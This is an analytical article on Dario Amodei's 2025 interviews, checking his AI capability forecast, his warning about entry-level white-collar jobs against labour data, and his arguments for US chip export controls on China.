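# Dario Amodei's 2025 interviews on jobs, China and the word "doomer"

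## The interviews and the forecast they share

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models. He studied physics, moved into computational neuroscience at Princeton and then turned to AI because he had concluded that biology's problems were too complex for human researchers to solve unaided. At OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, he led the scaling up of the language model GPT-3 and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. In 2021 he and his sister Daniela, now Anthropic's president, led a group of former OpenAI researchers in founding Anthropic with a focus on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). The company's stock market listing in November 2026 raised a record $81.3 billion, CBS News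 reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Amodei had talked about the risks of AI for years, but in 2025 he did it more often and more bluntly. Anthropic had decided on this. Jack Clark, another co-founder, told Politico in March that he and the company would be "more forthright" that year, especially about the speed of progress. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), who copied the remark onto a blog, normally ignores such talk from AI labs, because they are raising money and trying to influence US policy at the same time. Willison made an exception for Clark on the strength of Clark's long-running newsletter. The main appearances were these:

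- 5 February, *ChinaTalk*: Schneider (2025), in *ChinaTalk*, asked Amodei about competition with China, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model.
- 28 February, *Hard Fork*: Kevin Roose and Casey Newton host this technology podcast. The episode, *Anthropic's C.E.O. Dario Amodei on Surviving the A.I. Endgame*, from The New York Times (2025), followed the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by four days.
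- 10 March, Council on Foreign Relations: Mike Froman, president of this American foreign-policy institute, questioned Amodei before an audience, as recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025).
- 28 May, Axios: Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen, two founders of the news site, interviewed Amodei in the week after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Here he warned that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs.
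- 30 July, *Big Technology Podcast*: Alex Kantrowitz, who was writing a profile of Amodei, spoke with him at Anthropic's headquarters. The Singju Post (2025) published a transcript.

Amodei voiced his anger at the word "doomer" in the last of these interviews, on *Big Technology*. Lichtenberg (2025) reported on it two days later in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*.

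### *Hard Fork*, biological weapons and the Paris summit

The model that prompted Amodei's *Hard Fork* interview has an "extended thinking" mode, which users can turn on or off. When it is on, Claude works through a hard problem step by step before answering, according to Anthropic's system card for the model (the technical document released with it). Bloomberg Businessweek reported that days before the release, senior members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that, without the right safeguards, people could use the model to help create bioweapons.

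On the podcast, Amodei warned that within three to six months, models might be able to seriously help someone trying to build a biological weapon.

Anthropic sorts its precautions into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Under ASL-2, which covered every Claude model up to then, the company trains models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and guards against opportunistic theft of their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. ASL-3 applies to models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make and use such weapons, and it adds defences against sophisticated non-state attackers. In its report on the ASL-3 measures, Anthropic judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below that threshold for ASL-2 to suffice. But the model had improved somewhat on tests that stand in for weapons work, and the company expected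 later models to soon approach or cross the threshold. It decided to apply the ASL-3 safeguards to its next top model even if nobody had yet shown they were needed.

Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025, with Claude Opus 4, twelve weeks after the interview. The timing fits Amodei's window, but Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it had not determined whether Opus 4 required the protections. It could no longer clearly rule out the need, as it had for earlier models. Anthropic also wrote the threshold, ran the tests and made the decision, so the forecast's accuracy is weaker evidence about the danger itself than about Amodei's ability to predict his own company's conduct.

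His other complaint on *Hard Fork* was about the AI Action Summit, where governments and AI companies had met in Paris earlier in February. Anthropic had already put out a statement that was polite to the French hosts but asked for more urgency about the risks of AI, the lead of democracies and the economic upheaval to come. Amodei was less polite in a passage that the software developer Manton Reece (2025) transcribed. He advised public officials and company leaders to be careful what they said, because people would look back in 2026 and 2027, and "some people are going to look like fools." He admitted that not wanting to be one of them drove a lot of his thinking. The episode notes lead with a gentler line: "I'm just worried that it'll be a shock to people when it happens."

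### Scaling laws and the country of geniuses

The "it" Amodei referred to is a forecast, and his arguments about jobs, China and safety all depend on it. The forecast starts from scaling laws, the observed pattern that AI models improve smoothly as more computation and data go into training them. Jared Kaplan, Amodei and colleagues measured this pattern in the 2020 paper *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that a model's error in predicting the next piece of text falls as a power of the computation used in training, with an exponent of about 0.05. Ten times the computation therefore multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11 percent. This improvement is modest, but it is useful for forecasting because it continued at a predictable rate as computation increased.

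The law describes prediction error, however, and doesn't specify how low that error must be before a model can do a lawyer's work. Amodei instead extrapolates from what models have done so far. He said on *Big Technology* that models were barely coherent a few years earlier, then reached the level of a smart high-school student, and by mid-2025 were approaching that of a smart undergraduate or doctoral student. He also cited SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, on which scores had risen from about 3 percent to between 72 and 80 percent in 18 months.

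Amodei calls the whole process the exponential, in which capability, spending and revenue all multiply year after year. Developers' gains first came from pre-training, in which a model learns from a large body of internet text. They then added reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Amodei saw both stages scaling up together and expected nothing to block them. He conceded that reinforcement learning had done more for mathematics and code than for subjective tasks, but called that a temporary obstacle.

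Kantrowitz raised two objections to this. The first was that many people in the industry were talking about diminishing returns from scale. Amodei replied that Anthropic saw none in its own models. The second was the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that language models lack continual learning. A new employee gets better at the job over months, while a model's abilities are fixed when training ends. Amodei answered that a Nobel Prize winner who could not read new textbooks or absorb new information would be handicapped, but ten million of them would still make a lot of breakthroughs in biology. He added that models do learn within a conversation, and that developers could in principle lengthen the conversation to 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. His reply is a good one for research, where many solvers can divide up a problem, but less obviously so for an ordinary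 office job, much of which consists of knowing how things are done in that office.

Amodei calls the end point of his forecast a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he defined this AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to do anything a person can do through a computer, and able to work alone on a task for days or weeks. Millions of copies would run at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. In the sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he asked what a national security official would make of such a country if it appeared in about 2027. The country has a population of 50 million in the passage that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted.

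The forecast date hardly changed during 2025. In its Paris statement, Anthropic expected systems of this kind "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and almost certainly by 2030. In March, Clark said late 2026 or early 2027. Kantrowitz, who had interviewed more than two dozen of Amodei's colleagues and competitors, told Amodei they said his timeline was about the shortest of any major lab leader's.

### One-sixteenth of the way

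Amodei gave an arithmetical explanation for why so few people shared this expectation. If something doubles every six months, he said on *Big Technology*, then two years before the end it looks only one-sixteenth of the way there. The four doublings still to come will multiply its size by 16, but an observer at that point may reasonably conclude that not much is going on.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes the end point. At the one-sixteenth mark, an exponential that will continue looks the same as one that is about to flatten, so the example explains why people might miss a boom but isn't evidence that one is coming.

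He applied the idea to Anthropic's revenue, which had grown from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024, and to about $4.5 billion by the end of July 2025. He said that if this growth continued for two more years, revenue would be "well into the hundred billions", though he was careful not to predict it. Revenue that grows tenfold each year doubles every 3.6 months, much faster than in his example. At that rate, $4.5 billion would become $450 billion by July 2027, while doubling every six months would bring it to $72 billion.

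Amodei gave figures that allow a check in February 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). He said Anthropic's revenue grew from $1 billion to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. The higher figure has to be an annual rate reached by December, since Anthropic took in only $1.4 billion in the whole third quarter, according to a company filing with US regulators cited in Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026).

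| Date | Revenue, as an annual rate | Growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | $100 million | – |
| End of 2024 | $1 billion | 10 times in 12 months |
| End of July 2025 | about $4.5 billion | 4.5 times in 7 months |
| End of 2025 | $9–10 billion | about 2 times in 5 months |
| 31 October 2026 | about $81 billion | 8 to 9 times in 10 months |

Growing tenfold a year from $4.5 billion in July 2025, revenue would have reached $80 billion by the end of October 2026. The actual figure was $81 billion. The size of the business in July 2025 was therefore a poor guide to its size fifteen months later, when it was eighteen times as large, and Amodei's warning about exponentials has held up well on revenue.

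The last figure is a run rate, which one strong month can inflate. Anthropic calculates it by multiplying the usage fees of the past 28 days by 13 and adding twelve times its monthly subscriptions. Revenue under standard accounting rules was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $68 billion a year. Growth is also slowing. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue rose 47 percent from the previous quarter, after rising 144 percent the quarter before. The doubling time has therefore grown from a little over two months to more than five. At the newer pace, the run rate would still be in the hundreds of billions by July 2027, at roughly $255 billion, but Anthropic warned investors that growth may slow sharply from here.

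Profit has been less steady. Amodei had told Kantrowitz to think of each model as a separate venture. In his hypothetical example, a model that costs $100 million to train earns $200 million the next year, but the company spends $1 billion on its successor that same year, leaving a loss of $800 million. Each model is profitable while the company loses money, and this can continue as long as the next model justifies the larger investment. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

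All this measures what customers will pay for AI. It is only indirect evidence about the predicted "country of geniuses", because sales can multiply even if models are very useful but fall short of genius.

### How sure Amodei was, and where the forecast stands

On *Hard Fork* in February, Amodei put his confidence in the forecast at 70 to 80 percent. In July he said there was a 20 or 25 percent chance that models would stop getting better at some point in the next two years, because of a lack of data or computation or for reasons nobody understood. He said that if that happened, everyone would make fun of him for his warnings, and he was fine with that. He was much less sure how fast companies would adopt the technology, or when it would produce medical cures.

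The two probabilities look as though they cover every outcome, which is a little odd. Suppose the geniuses can arrive on time only if progress continues. Then the chance of their arrival is the chance of no stall, at most 80 percent, multiplied by the chance that they arrive given no stall. For the result to reach even 70 percent, the second factor must be at least 0.70 ÷ 0.80, or about 88 percent. Amodei was in effect treating continued progress as almost enough by itself. That leaves at most a 10 percent chance that models improve every year and still fall short at the end of 2027, an outcome many of his critics would have considered more likely than not.

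Amodei has since loosened the date slightly. At Davos in January 2026, according to a transcript Kevin Gee (2026) published, he was asked whether his forecast of 2026 or 2027 still stood and said it would not turn out to be "that far off". Fortune (2026) reported that he wrote the same month that powerful AI could come in as little as one to two years, which moves the early end of the range to 2027. In February he told Patel that the exponential had gone about as he expected, give or take a year or two.

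Progress had not stalled by December 2026. Earlier that year, Amodei had called the evidence of AI's power "undeniable". His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that exposed serious cybersecurity risks, which could disrupt finance and critical infrastructure. Cybersecurity is a demanding field, but it is only one field, and the forecast covers any work done on a computer. About thirteen months remained for that broader claim to come true.

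## The warning about entry-level office jobs

On 28 May 2025, Axios reported Amodei's warning that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. VandeHei and Allen paraphrased him for both figures. The closest direct quotation describes a scenario in which AI cures cancer, the economy grows by 10 percent a year and 20 percent of people have no job. Amodei later confirmed the jobs figure in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he wrote that he had predicted AI "could displace" half of these jobs in one to five years. He did not repeat the unemployment range there.

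The word "could" makes the forecast hard to refute, and the forecast period runs until the end of May 2030. Later accounts have often been less careful. On the day of the interview, Morris (2025), in *Anthropic CEO warns AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs*, kept both "could" and "entry-level". By January 2026, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, had changed "could" to "will". Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, left out "entry-level", and so did SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, written by Stanford economists. Leaving out "entry-level" at least triples the number of jobs at stake, on the official counts given below.

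### From programming to the rest of the office

Amodei had set out his reasoning in March at the Council on Foreign Relations, using programming as the example because AI was advancing fastest there. He expected AI to be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months, and thought it might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. Programmers would still decide what an app should do, how it should work with other people's code and whether the design was secure. He thought programmers would become more productive as long as AI was bad at some of these tasks. But he expected AI to eventually take over those tasks too, and the same to happen in every industry.

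He also told Froman that the most divisive outcome would be for AI to take a random half of all jobs, because society would in effect be telling half its members that they were useless. He thought it would be better for everyone to face the problem together. If AI took half the junior jobs and left the senior ones alone, the result would be close to the outcome he wanted to avoid.

Anthropic's usage data showed that people were mainly using its models to help with their work, but in the Axios interview Amodei expected companies to shift towards replacing workers through automation in "as little as a couple of years or less." VandeHei and Allen wrote that employers would first stop opening new positions, then stop refilling the ones people left, and finally replace existing staff. This order helps explain why the warning is about junior jobs. A company that stops hiring saves money without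 dismissing anyone, but leaves fewer openings for people who have not started work yet.

The deadline for the 90 percent forecast fell between June and September 2025. The forecast is hard to assess because Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant. Kahn judged in January 2026 that it was largely true of Anthropic but wrong for code overall, since AI was writing about 20 to 40 percent at most other businesses. Amodei was therefore roughly right about what the models could do but overestimated how quickly other companies would use them, and his jobs forecast depends on both.

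Even if the forecast about code were correct, job losses would not directly follow. Amodei noted in a footnote to his January essay that software engineers also test programs, manage cloud computing and revise products, so a model that writes all the code would still do only part of the job.

### Public warning and a token tax

Amodei's first remedy was the warning itself, which he thought would leave workers a little better off even if it led to nothing else. His second was measurement, through data such as Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks how people in different occupations use Claude. He hoped other AI companies would release similar data. Axios also listed briefing Congress, retraining workers and helping them use AI as an aid, which might slow their replacement.

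Amodei's most specific proposal was a "token tax", named after the small units of text that models process. Each time an AI company earned revenue from someone using a model, perhaps 3 percent would go to the government for redistribution. He noted that the tax would be against his own economic interest.

VandeHei and Allen wrote that the tax could raise trillions of dollars. At Anthropic's October 2026 run rate of about $81 billion, it would raise $2.4 billion a year. Even if AI companies, chipmakers and related businesses together earned about $3 trillion a year, as Amodei imagined in January, a 3 percent tax would raise $90 billion a year and take eleven years to reach the first trillion. Divided among the extra unemployed people his forecast implies, $90 billion is about $8,800 each per year at 10 percent unemployment and $3,300 at 20 percent. That might pay for retraining, but it is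 far less than a salary. By January he was arguing for progressive taxation more broadly, either general or aimed at AI companies.

### How many jobs the forecast requires

The US labour force had 170.5 million people in November 2026, of whom 6.9 million (4.0 percent) were unemployed, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). At a rate of 10 percent, 10.2 million more people would be unemployed, and at 20 percent, 27.2 million more would be.

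Whether half of entry-level office jobs could account for that many people depends on which jobs are included. The table uses age as a rough substitute for seniority. It draws on two Bureau of Labor Statistics breakdowns of employment by age and occupation, one for 2025 and a more detailed one for 2024, *Employed persons by detailed occupation and age*. "White-collar" here covers management, professional, sales and office occupations.

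| Jobs counted as entry-level | Total | Half | Unemployment if half disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, business, finance and legal jobs, workers under 35 | 5.7 million | 2.9 million | 5.7% |
| All white-collar jobs, workers under 25 | 9.0 million | 4.5 million | 6.7% |
| All white-collar jobs, workers under 35 | 32.0 million | 16.0 million | 13.4% |

The calculation assumes that everyone who loses a job keeps looking for work without finding any, and that nobody else's employment changes. The rate would be lower if some of them took other jobs or stopped looking, and higher if their reduced spending put shop and restaurant staff out of work as well.

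Only the broadest count, which includes nurses, teachers and shop cashiers, puts unemployment above 10 percent, and none puts it as high as 20 percent. Reaching 20 percent would require the loss of 85 percent of white-collar jobs held by people under 35, or about 27 percent of the 102 million white-collar jobs held by people of any age. The entry-level job losses Amodei forecasts would therefore not be enough to push unemployment into the upper half of his range without something else, such as heavy job losses among senior staff or a deep recession.

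### Huang, the economists and the charge of hype

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said at the VivaTech conference in Paris in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. He accused Amodei of wanting control of the industry. He also argued that AI would change everyone's job and make some obsolete, but that companies that become more productive tend to hire more people. Economists call the mistake Huang was describing the "lump of labor" fallacy, the assumption that the amount of work to be done is fixed.

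Amodei's fullest reply came in the January essay, and he conceded most of the history. Machines first helped farmers with parts of their work, then did most of it, and finally did nearly all of it. Around 90 percent of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and the share is now in the low single digits, yet farm workers found jobs in factories and later in offices. He gave four reasons to expect a worse result this time:

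- AI is improving faster than earlier technologies did, so people have less time to adapt.
- It covers a wide range of mental work. A junior lawyer who loses a job can't easily move to finance or consulting if AI is disrupting those at the same time.
- It is advancing from the bottom of the ability range upwards, and retraining does little for people whose difficulty is general ability.
- Developers find a model's weaknesses and train the next one to remove them, so the gaps that usually leave work for people may not last.

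Amodei acknowledged that speed alone would make the transition more painful but wouldn't prevent a recovery. His case for lasting harm depends much more on the breadth of work AI can do. Huang's argument fails if AI can also do a growing company's new work, because the company then wouldn't need people for it.

Even then, economists can appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even when one is better at everything, provided their relative strengths differ. Amodei called it "very powerful" in March 2025. By the following January he thought it would start to break down if AI were thousands of times more productive than people, because small transaction costs could outweigh the gains from hiring a person, and wages might be very low in any case. He is right about wages, because if a model can do a day's work for one dollar, an employer has little reason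 to pay a person more for it. But low pay would lead to mass unemployment only if wages couldn't fall that far or people refused to work for so little.

Other doubts concern speed, since companies adopt new technology slowly even when it works. Amodei said he had already allowed for this by giving the jobs forecast up to five years, though he expected sufficiently capable AI much sooner. He added that start-ups would help older companies adopt AI or else take their customers. AI-written code has spread slowly outside Anthropic, which is a reason to allow more time than he did.

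High growth and high unemployment are also an odd combination, since companies normally hire when output is rising quickly. Suppose the economy grew by 10 percent a year for five years while unemployment rose from 4 to 20 percent. Output would be 61 percent higher with a sixth fewer people working, so output per worker would have to rise by about 14 percent a year. The long-run US average is around 2 percent. This is an extreme assumption, but not a contradictory one if AI can replace workers across the economy. A policy paper from Anthropic cites work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which output doubles while wages collapse.

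Some people also suspect that the warning is advertising. An AI company benefits when employers believe its product can replace staff, and Amodei gave the Axios interview after a day on stage promoting Claude's abilities. He answered sceptics by asking, "Well, what if they're right?" That question is a good reason to prepare for mass job losses, but it isn't evidence that they are likely. Kahn called the January essay as much a marketing message as a prophecy, but did not think Amodei was insincere. A better defence against the charge is that Anthropic has published labour-market research that undercuts its chief executive's warning.

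### Two changes of tone in 2026

In May 2026, Amodei appeared in New York with Jamie Dimon, head of JPMorgan Chase, and sounded much more hopeful. He said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, people do the other 10 percent, which expands to fill their time, and they become about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, presented this as a change of narrative and wondered whether new evidence or political pressure had prompted it.

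Amodei had made this argument before. In January he used the same percentages to describe the middle stage of farming's mechanisation, and the programmers he described in March 2025 were in the same position. In May he left out the last stage, when machines take the remaining 10 percent.

He was drawing on the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Efficiency made steam power cheaper, so people used more of it. The effect on jobs depends on how much more customers buy. If lawyers become ten times as productive and their fees fall to match, law firms need as many lawyers as before only if clients buy ten times as much legal work. If clients buy three times as much, 70 percent of the jobs disappear.

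Amodei said companies could choose between doing the same work with fewer resources and doing more with the resources they had. He also warned that AI was moving faster than all previous technologies and could cause "this big disruption". In June he argued that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*).

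### The labour market up to November 2026

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, is the best-known evidence that AI is affecting young workers. They used records from the payroll company ADP to track employment by age and occupation, starting before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment fell by 6 to 16 percent, depending on the comparison. The higher figure is relative to less exposed workers and adjusts for events that affect a whole company, such as a bad year. The researchers attributed the fall mainly to slower hiring, which Axios had said would come first.

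The study was not an experiment, and other things changed at about the same time. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* (2026) points to a slowdown in summer hiring of teenagers, even in sectors that AI hardly touches, as a sign of a generally weaker economy. But a weaker economy should hurt young workers whether or not their jobs are exposed to AI, and the Stanford team found a gap between the two groups.

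Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab looked for a much larger effect in October 2025. They reasoned that if AI were restructuring the economy, the mix of occupations across the whole workforce should be changing unusually fast. They found no unusually fast change in the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey. The two results are compatible, because people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs are too small a group to shift the national mix much.

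Anthropic's economists reached a similar conclusion in 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks people were using Claude to do, giving extra weight to full automation. They then compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with that among the 30 percent who had no measured exposure. The gap between the groups had not changed detectably since ChatGPT's release, although the method could detect a change of about one percentage point. But workers aged 22 to 25 were starting jobs in exposed occupations at a rate 14 percent lower than in 2022, a result that was barely statistically significant. Older workers had no such decline.

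Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, updated this analysis in July. Unemployment had been 4.2 percent in June, Lichtenberg reported, and it had not risen more in exposed jobs than in others. McCrory again found weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs. He attributed the lack of wider damage to AI's uneven abilities, since there was no occupation on the government's list in which Claude could handle every task. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year.

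This is strong evidence against mass displacement so far, but Amodei had not claimed that it was happening, and in January he agreed that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet. The evidence is weaker for young people. The government counts people as unemployed only if they are available for work and have looked for it in the past four weeks, or are on temporary layoff, so a graduate who fails to find a first job, stops looking and returns to university is not counted.

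The newest data have a similar problem. Unemployment fell from 4.5 percent in November 2025 to 4.0 percent a year later, but the share of adults in work also fell, from 59.6 to 59.3 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The unemployment rate improved because fewer people were in the labour force. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, and economists found the report confusing, according to Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026).

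Unemployment among graduates aged 25 and over was 2.4 percent, down from 2.9 percent a year earlier, which would be unlikely if office work were collapsing. Finance is a possible exception. The sector has lost 129,000 jobs since a peak in May 2025, the month of the Axios interview, but it employs about nine million people, and AI is only one possible cause of the losses.

If McCrory is right about the year to July 2027, Amodei's window will then have 34 months left. For unemployment to rise from today's level to 10 percent in that time, the number of unemployed people would have to grow by about 300,000 a month, or by 800,000 a month to reach 20 percent. The lower figure has a precedent, but it took a financial crisis to double US unemployment from 5 to 10 percent between 2007 and 2009.

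## The case for keeping advanced chips from China

If AI as capable as a country of geniuses could arrive in 2026 or 2027, it matters a great deal which governments have it. According to The New York Times, the *Hard Fork* interview covered the AI arms race with China. Amodei had set out his reasoning in January 2025 in the essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote it because many people had concluded from a cheap Chinese model that US export controls on chips had failed, and he thought the opposite.

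### The rules in early 2025 and the DeepSeek shock

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The first rules capped a combination of a chip's computing power and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with a chip that had slower connections, and the US closed that loophole a year later. Three chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation mattered to the argument in early 2025:

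| Chip | Main features | Sale to China in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | The standard AI chip in US data centres | Illegal since its release |
| H800 | Slower connections, to fit the 2022 limits | Legal at first, illegal since October 2023 |
| H20 | Poor for training models, good for running them | Legal |

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and said training it cost about $6 million. In January it added a stage of reinforcement learning to produce R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Nvidia's shares fell about 17 percent. Froman recalled "a fair degree of panic" and talk of a Sputnik moment, according to The Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025).

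Critics could argue that the controls didn't work, because a Chinese company had nearly caught up despite them. They could also argue that if a good model cost only a few million dollars, the number of chips a country owned no longer mattered much.

Amodei argued that DeepSeek had plenty of chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that it owned about 50,000 Hopper chips of all three kinds. Amodei guessed that this was a third to a half of what a major US AI company had. He told ChinaTalk that US export controls were never designed to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. About 10,000 of DeepSeek's chips were reportedly H100s, which someone must have smuggled or bought through a shell company. DeepSeek has not confirmed any of this, and Nvidia said DeepSeek had complied fully with the rules.

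### The arithmetic of a cheap model

Amodei responded to the second conclusion by arguing that AI gets cheaper all the time. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold a year, as developers find more efficient methods. A company matching a year-old American model should therefore expect to pay a quarter of the original price. V3 didn't quite match the American models, and Amodei judged that its ability was worth about half as much training. Together, the fourfold and twofold reductions meant that a price eight times lower was on trend.

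Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, his main comparison, cost "a few $10M's" to train. At $6 million, V3 would match the trend of an eightfold drop in cost if Sonnet had cost $48 million. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was only five times cheaper, and DeepSeek did slightly worse than the trend.

The calculation depends on two inputs, both of which are Amodei's guesses. His team had measured a yearly improvement of 1.68 times in 2020, and he thought the pace had increased a lot since. At the old rate, the expected discount would be 1.68 × 2, or about 3.4 times, and a fivefold discount would count as a real advance. His objection to comparing DeepSeek's $6 million with the billions that US companies spend was stronger. The $6 million paid for one training run, while the billions include research, failed attempts and hardware. DeepSeek's own chips cost about $1 billion.

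Amodei found it worrying that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, could make models near the frontier. Until then, only three to five companies, all American, had been able to do so. He thought DeepSeek's V3 model was close in performance to US models that were seven to ten months older.

Amodei argued that falling training costs don't weaken the case for controls, because companies put the savings into better models instead of buying fewer chips. In his made-up example, a $1 million model solves 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. A discovery then halves the cost of training. A company with $100 million can get the same 60 percent for $50 million, or spend the whole budget and reach about 66 percent. It will usually choose the better model, because that is worth more to customers. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said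 spending on models was rising about tenfold a year, easily outpacing the fourfold fall in costs.

A rival with a tenth of the money is 20 points behind in this example, both before and after the discovery, so efficiency doesn't make chips less important in a race. But it does let a country with few chips eventually reach any given ability. If the computing needed for a given ability falls fourfold each year, a developer with a tenth of the chips can match today's best model in about 20 months.

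### A million chips and two possible worlds

Amodei expected that building AI smarter than almost everyone at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. Several US companies would have both. If Chinese companies did too, there would be a "bipolar world" in which both countries had such AI. He thought China could direct more talent and money to military uses and, with its large industrial base, might take "a commanding lead on the global stage". If China couldn't get the chips, only the US and its allies would have this AI, at least for a while, creating a "unipolar world". Because AI can help build better AI, a temporary lead might become lasting.

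Both parts of this argument are speculative. Amodei didn't estimate how likely China would be to pull ahead from an equal position, and he wasn't sure that a unipolar world would last.

Amodei told ChinaTalk that a lead of more than two years wasn't feasible and that the US should aim for two. At his rate of cost reduction, fourfold a year, a two-year lead requires 16 times as many chips. If an American company had a million, its Chinese competitor could have no more than 62,500, which is not much above DeepSeek's reported stock. This assumes that Chinese engineers find efficiencies as fast as American ones, as DeepSeek's models suggest they do. If V3 was seven to ten months behind, the controls would have to more than double the lead to reach two years.

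### Smuggling, rented computing and the dispute with Nvidia

Amodei wrote that only well-enforced controls could keep China from getting millions of chips. Smuggling is the obvious difficulty, but in his view smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade and would struggle to hide $10 billion. On ChinaTalk, he put the cost of a million chips at tens of billions of dollars, "approaching 100 billion". If 50,000 chips cost $1 billion, a million would cost $20 billion, so the higher figure would have to include more expensive chips or the data centres around them.

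Anthropic and Nvidia argued publicly about the export controls in the spring of 2025. Anthropic asked for more enforcement money in a blog post. It said there were documented smuggling cases involving chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia denies 'tall tales' that chips are being smuggled*. It also mentioned smugglers who used "prosthetic baby bumps" and packed chips "alongside live lobsters". Nvidia, which loses sales because of the controls, called these stories "tall tales" and told American firms to focus on innovation, according to Fortune.

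The stories had some basis. HotHardware's *Catch Of The Day* traced them to two cases. In 2022, Chinese authorities reportedly caught a woman wearing a fake pregnant belly and carrying hundreds of Intel processors and some iPhones. In Hong Kong, vans carried dozens of graphics cards along with live lobsters. But neither case involved the heavy servers that train large AI models, so Nvidia's objection to the anecdotes had some merit.

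Anthropic's claim about the value of the trade has held up much better. In July 2025, Ars Technica's *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* (2025) put the total far above the figure in the blog post. Fortune (2026) reported that prosecutors had since charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme. Many cases are small. In Florida, prosecutors said a fake property company had shipped 400 chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. It would take 2,500 schemes of that size to deliver a million chips.

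The quarrel continued in August, when Nvidia accused Amodei of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source", that is, seeking rules to protect his company from freely available models. Anthropic replied that it stood by "strong and balanced export controls", according to Fortune (2025).

Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore, is a harder case for Amodei. It bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips and arranged nearly $12 billion in orders destined for Chinese companies, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). The company is accused of helping to funnel hundreds of thousands of advanced processors into China. If the accusations are true, $10 billion is easier to hide than Amodei thought, at least for long enough to matter.

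Megaspeed also rented computing power to Chinese customers, which US rules technically allowed. Amodei told ChinaTalk that renting worried him less than ownership, because the US can cut off access to a rented chip at once, while a country that owns chips can keep training new models. He accepted that customers keep any model they have already trained, and said that large-scale renting would eventually have to stop.

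### Copying a stronger model

Distillation lets a developer get a good model with fewer chips by training it to imitate a stronger model's answers, without repeating all the work that produced them. OpenAI reportedly had evidence that DeepSeek had done this. Amodei took no position on the accusation, and in his cost calculation he took DeepSeek's description of its training at face value.

He treated distillation as a security problem. Companies could look for it by comparing the mannerisms of two models, ideally with a statistical test. Some already hid their models' reasoning to make copying harder. He expected the contest between copiers and defenders to continue indefinitely, as it does elsewhere in cybersecurity.

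Distillation weakens the case for chip controls but doesn't destroy it. A developer can't distill a model until someone else has built it, so distillation alone is better for following than for overtaking. Running the millions of simultaneous copies that make up a country of geniuses also takes a lot of chips, however the model was trained. But a follower six months behind would still deprive the US of most of the two-year lead Amodei wanted.

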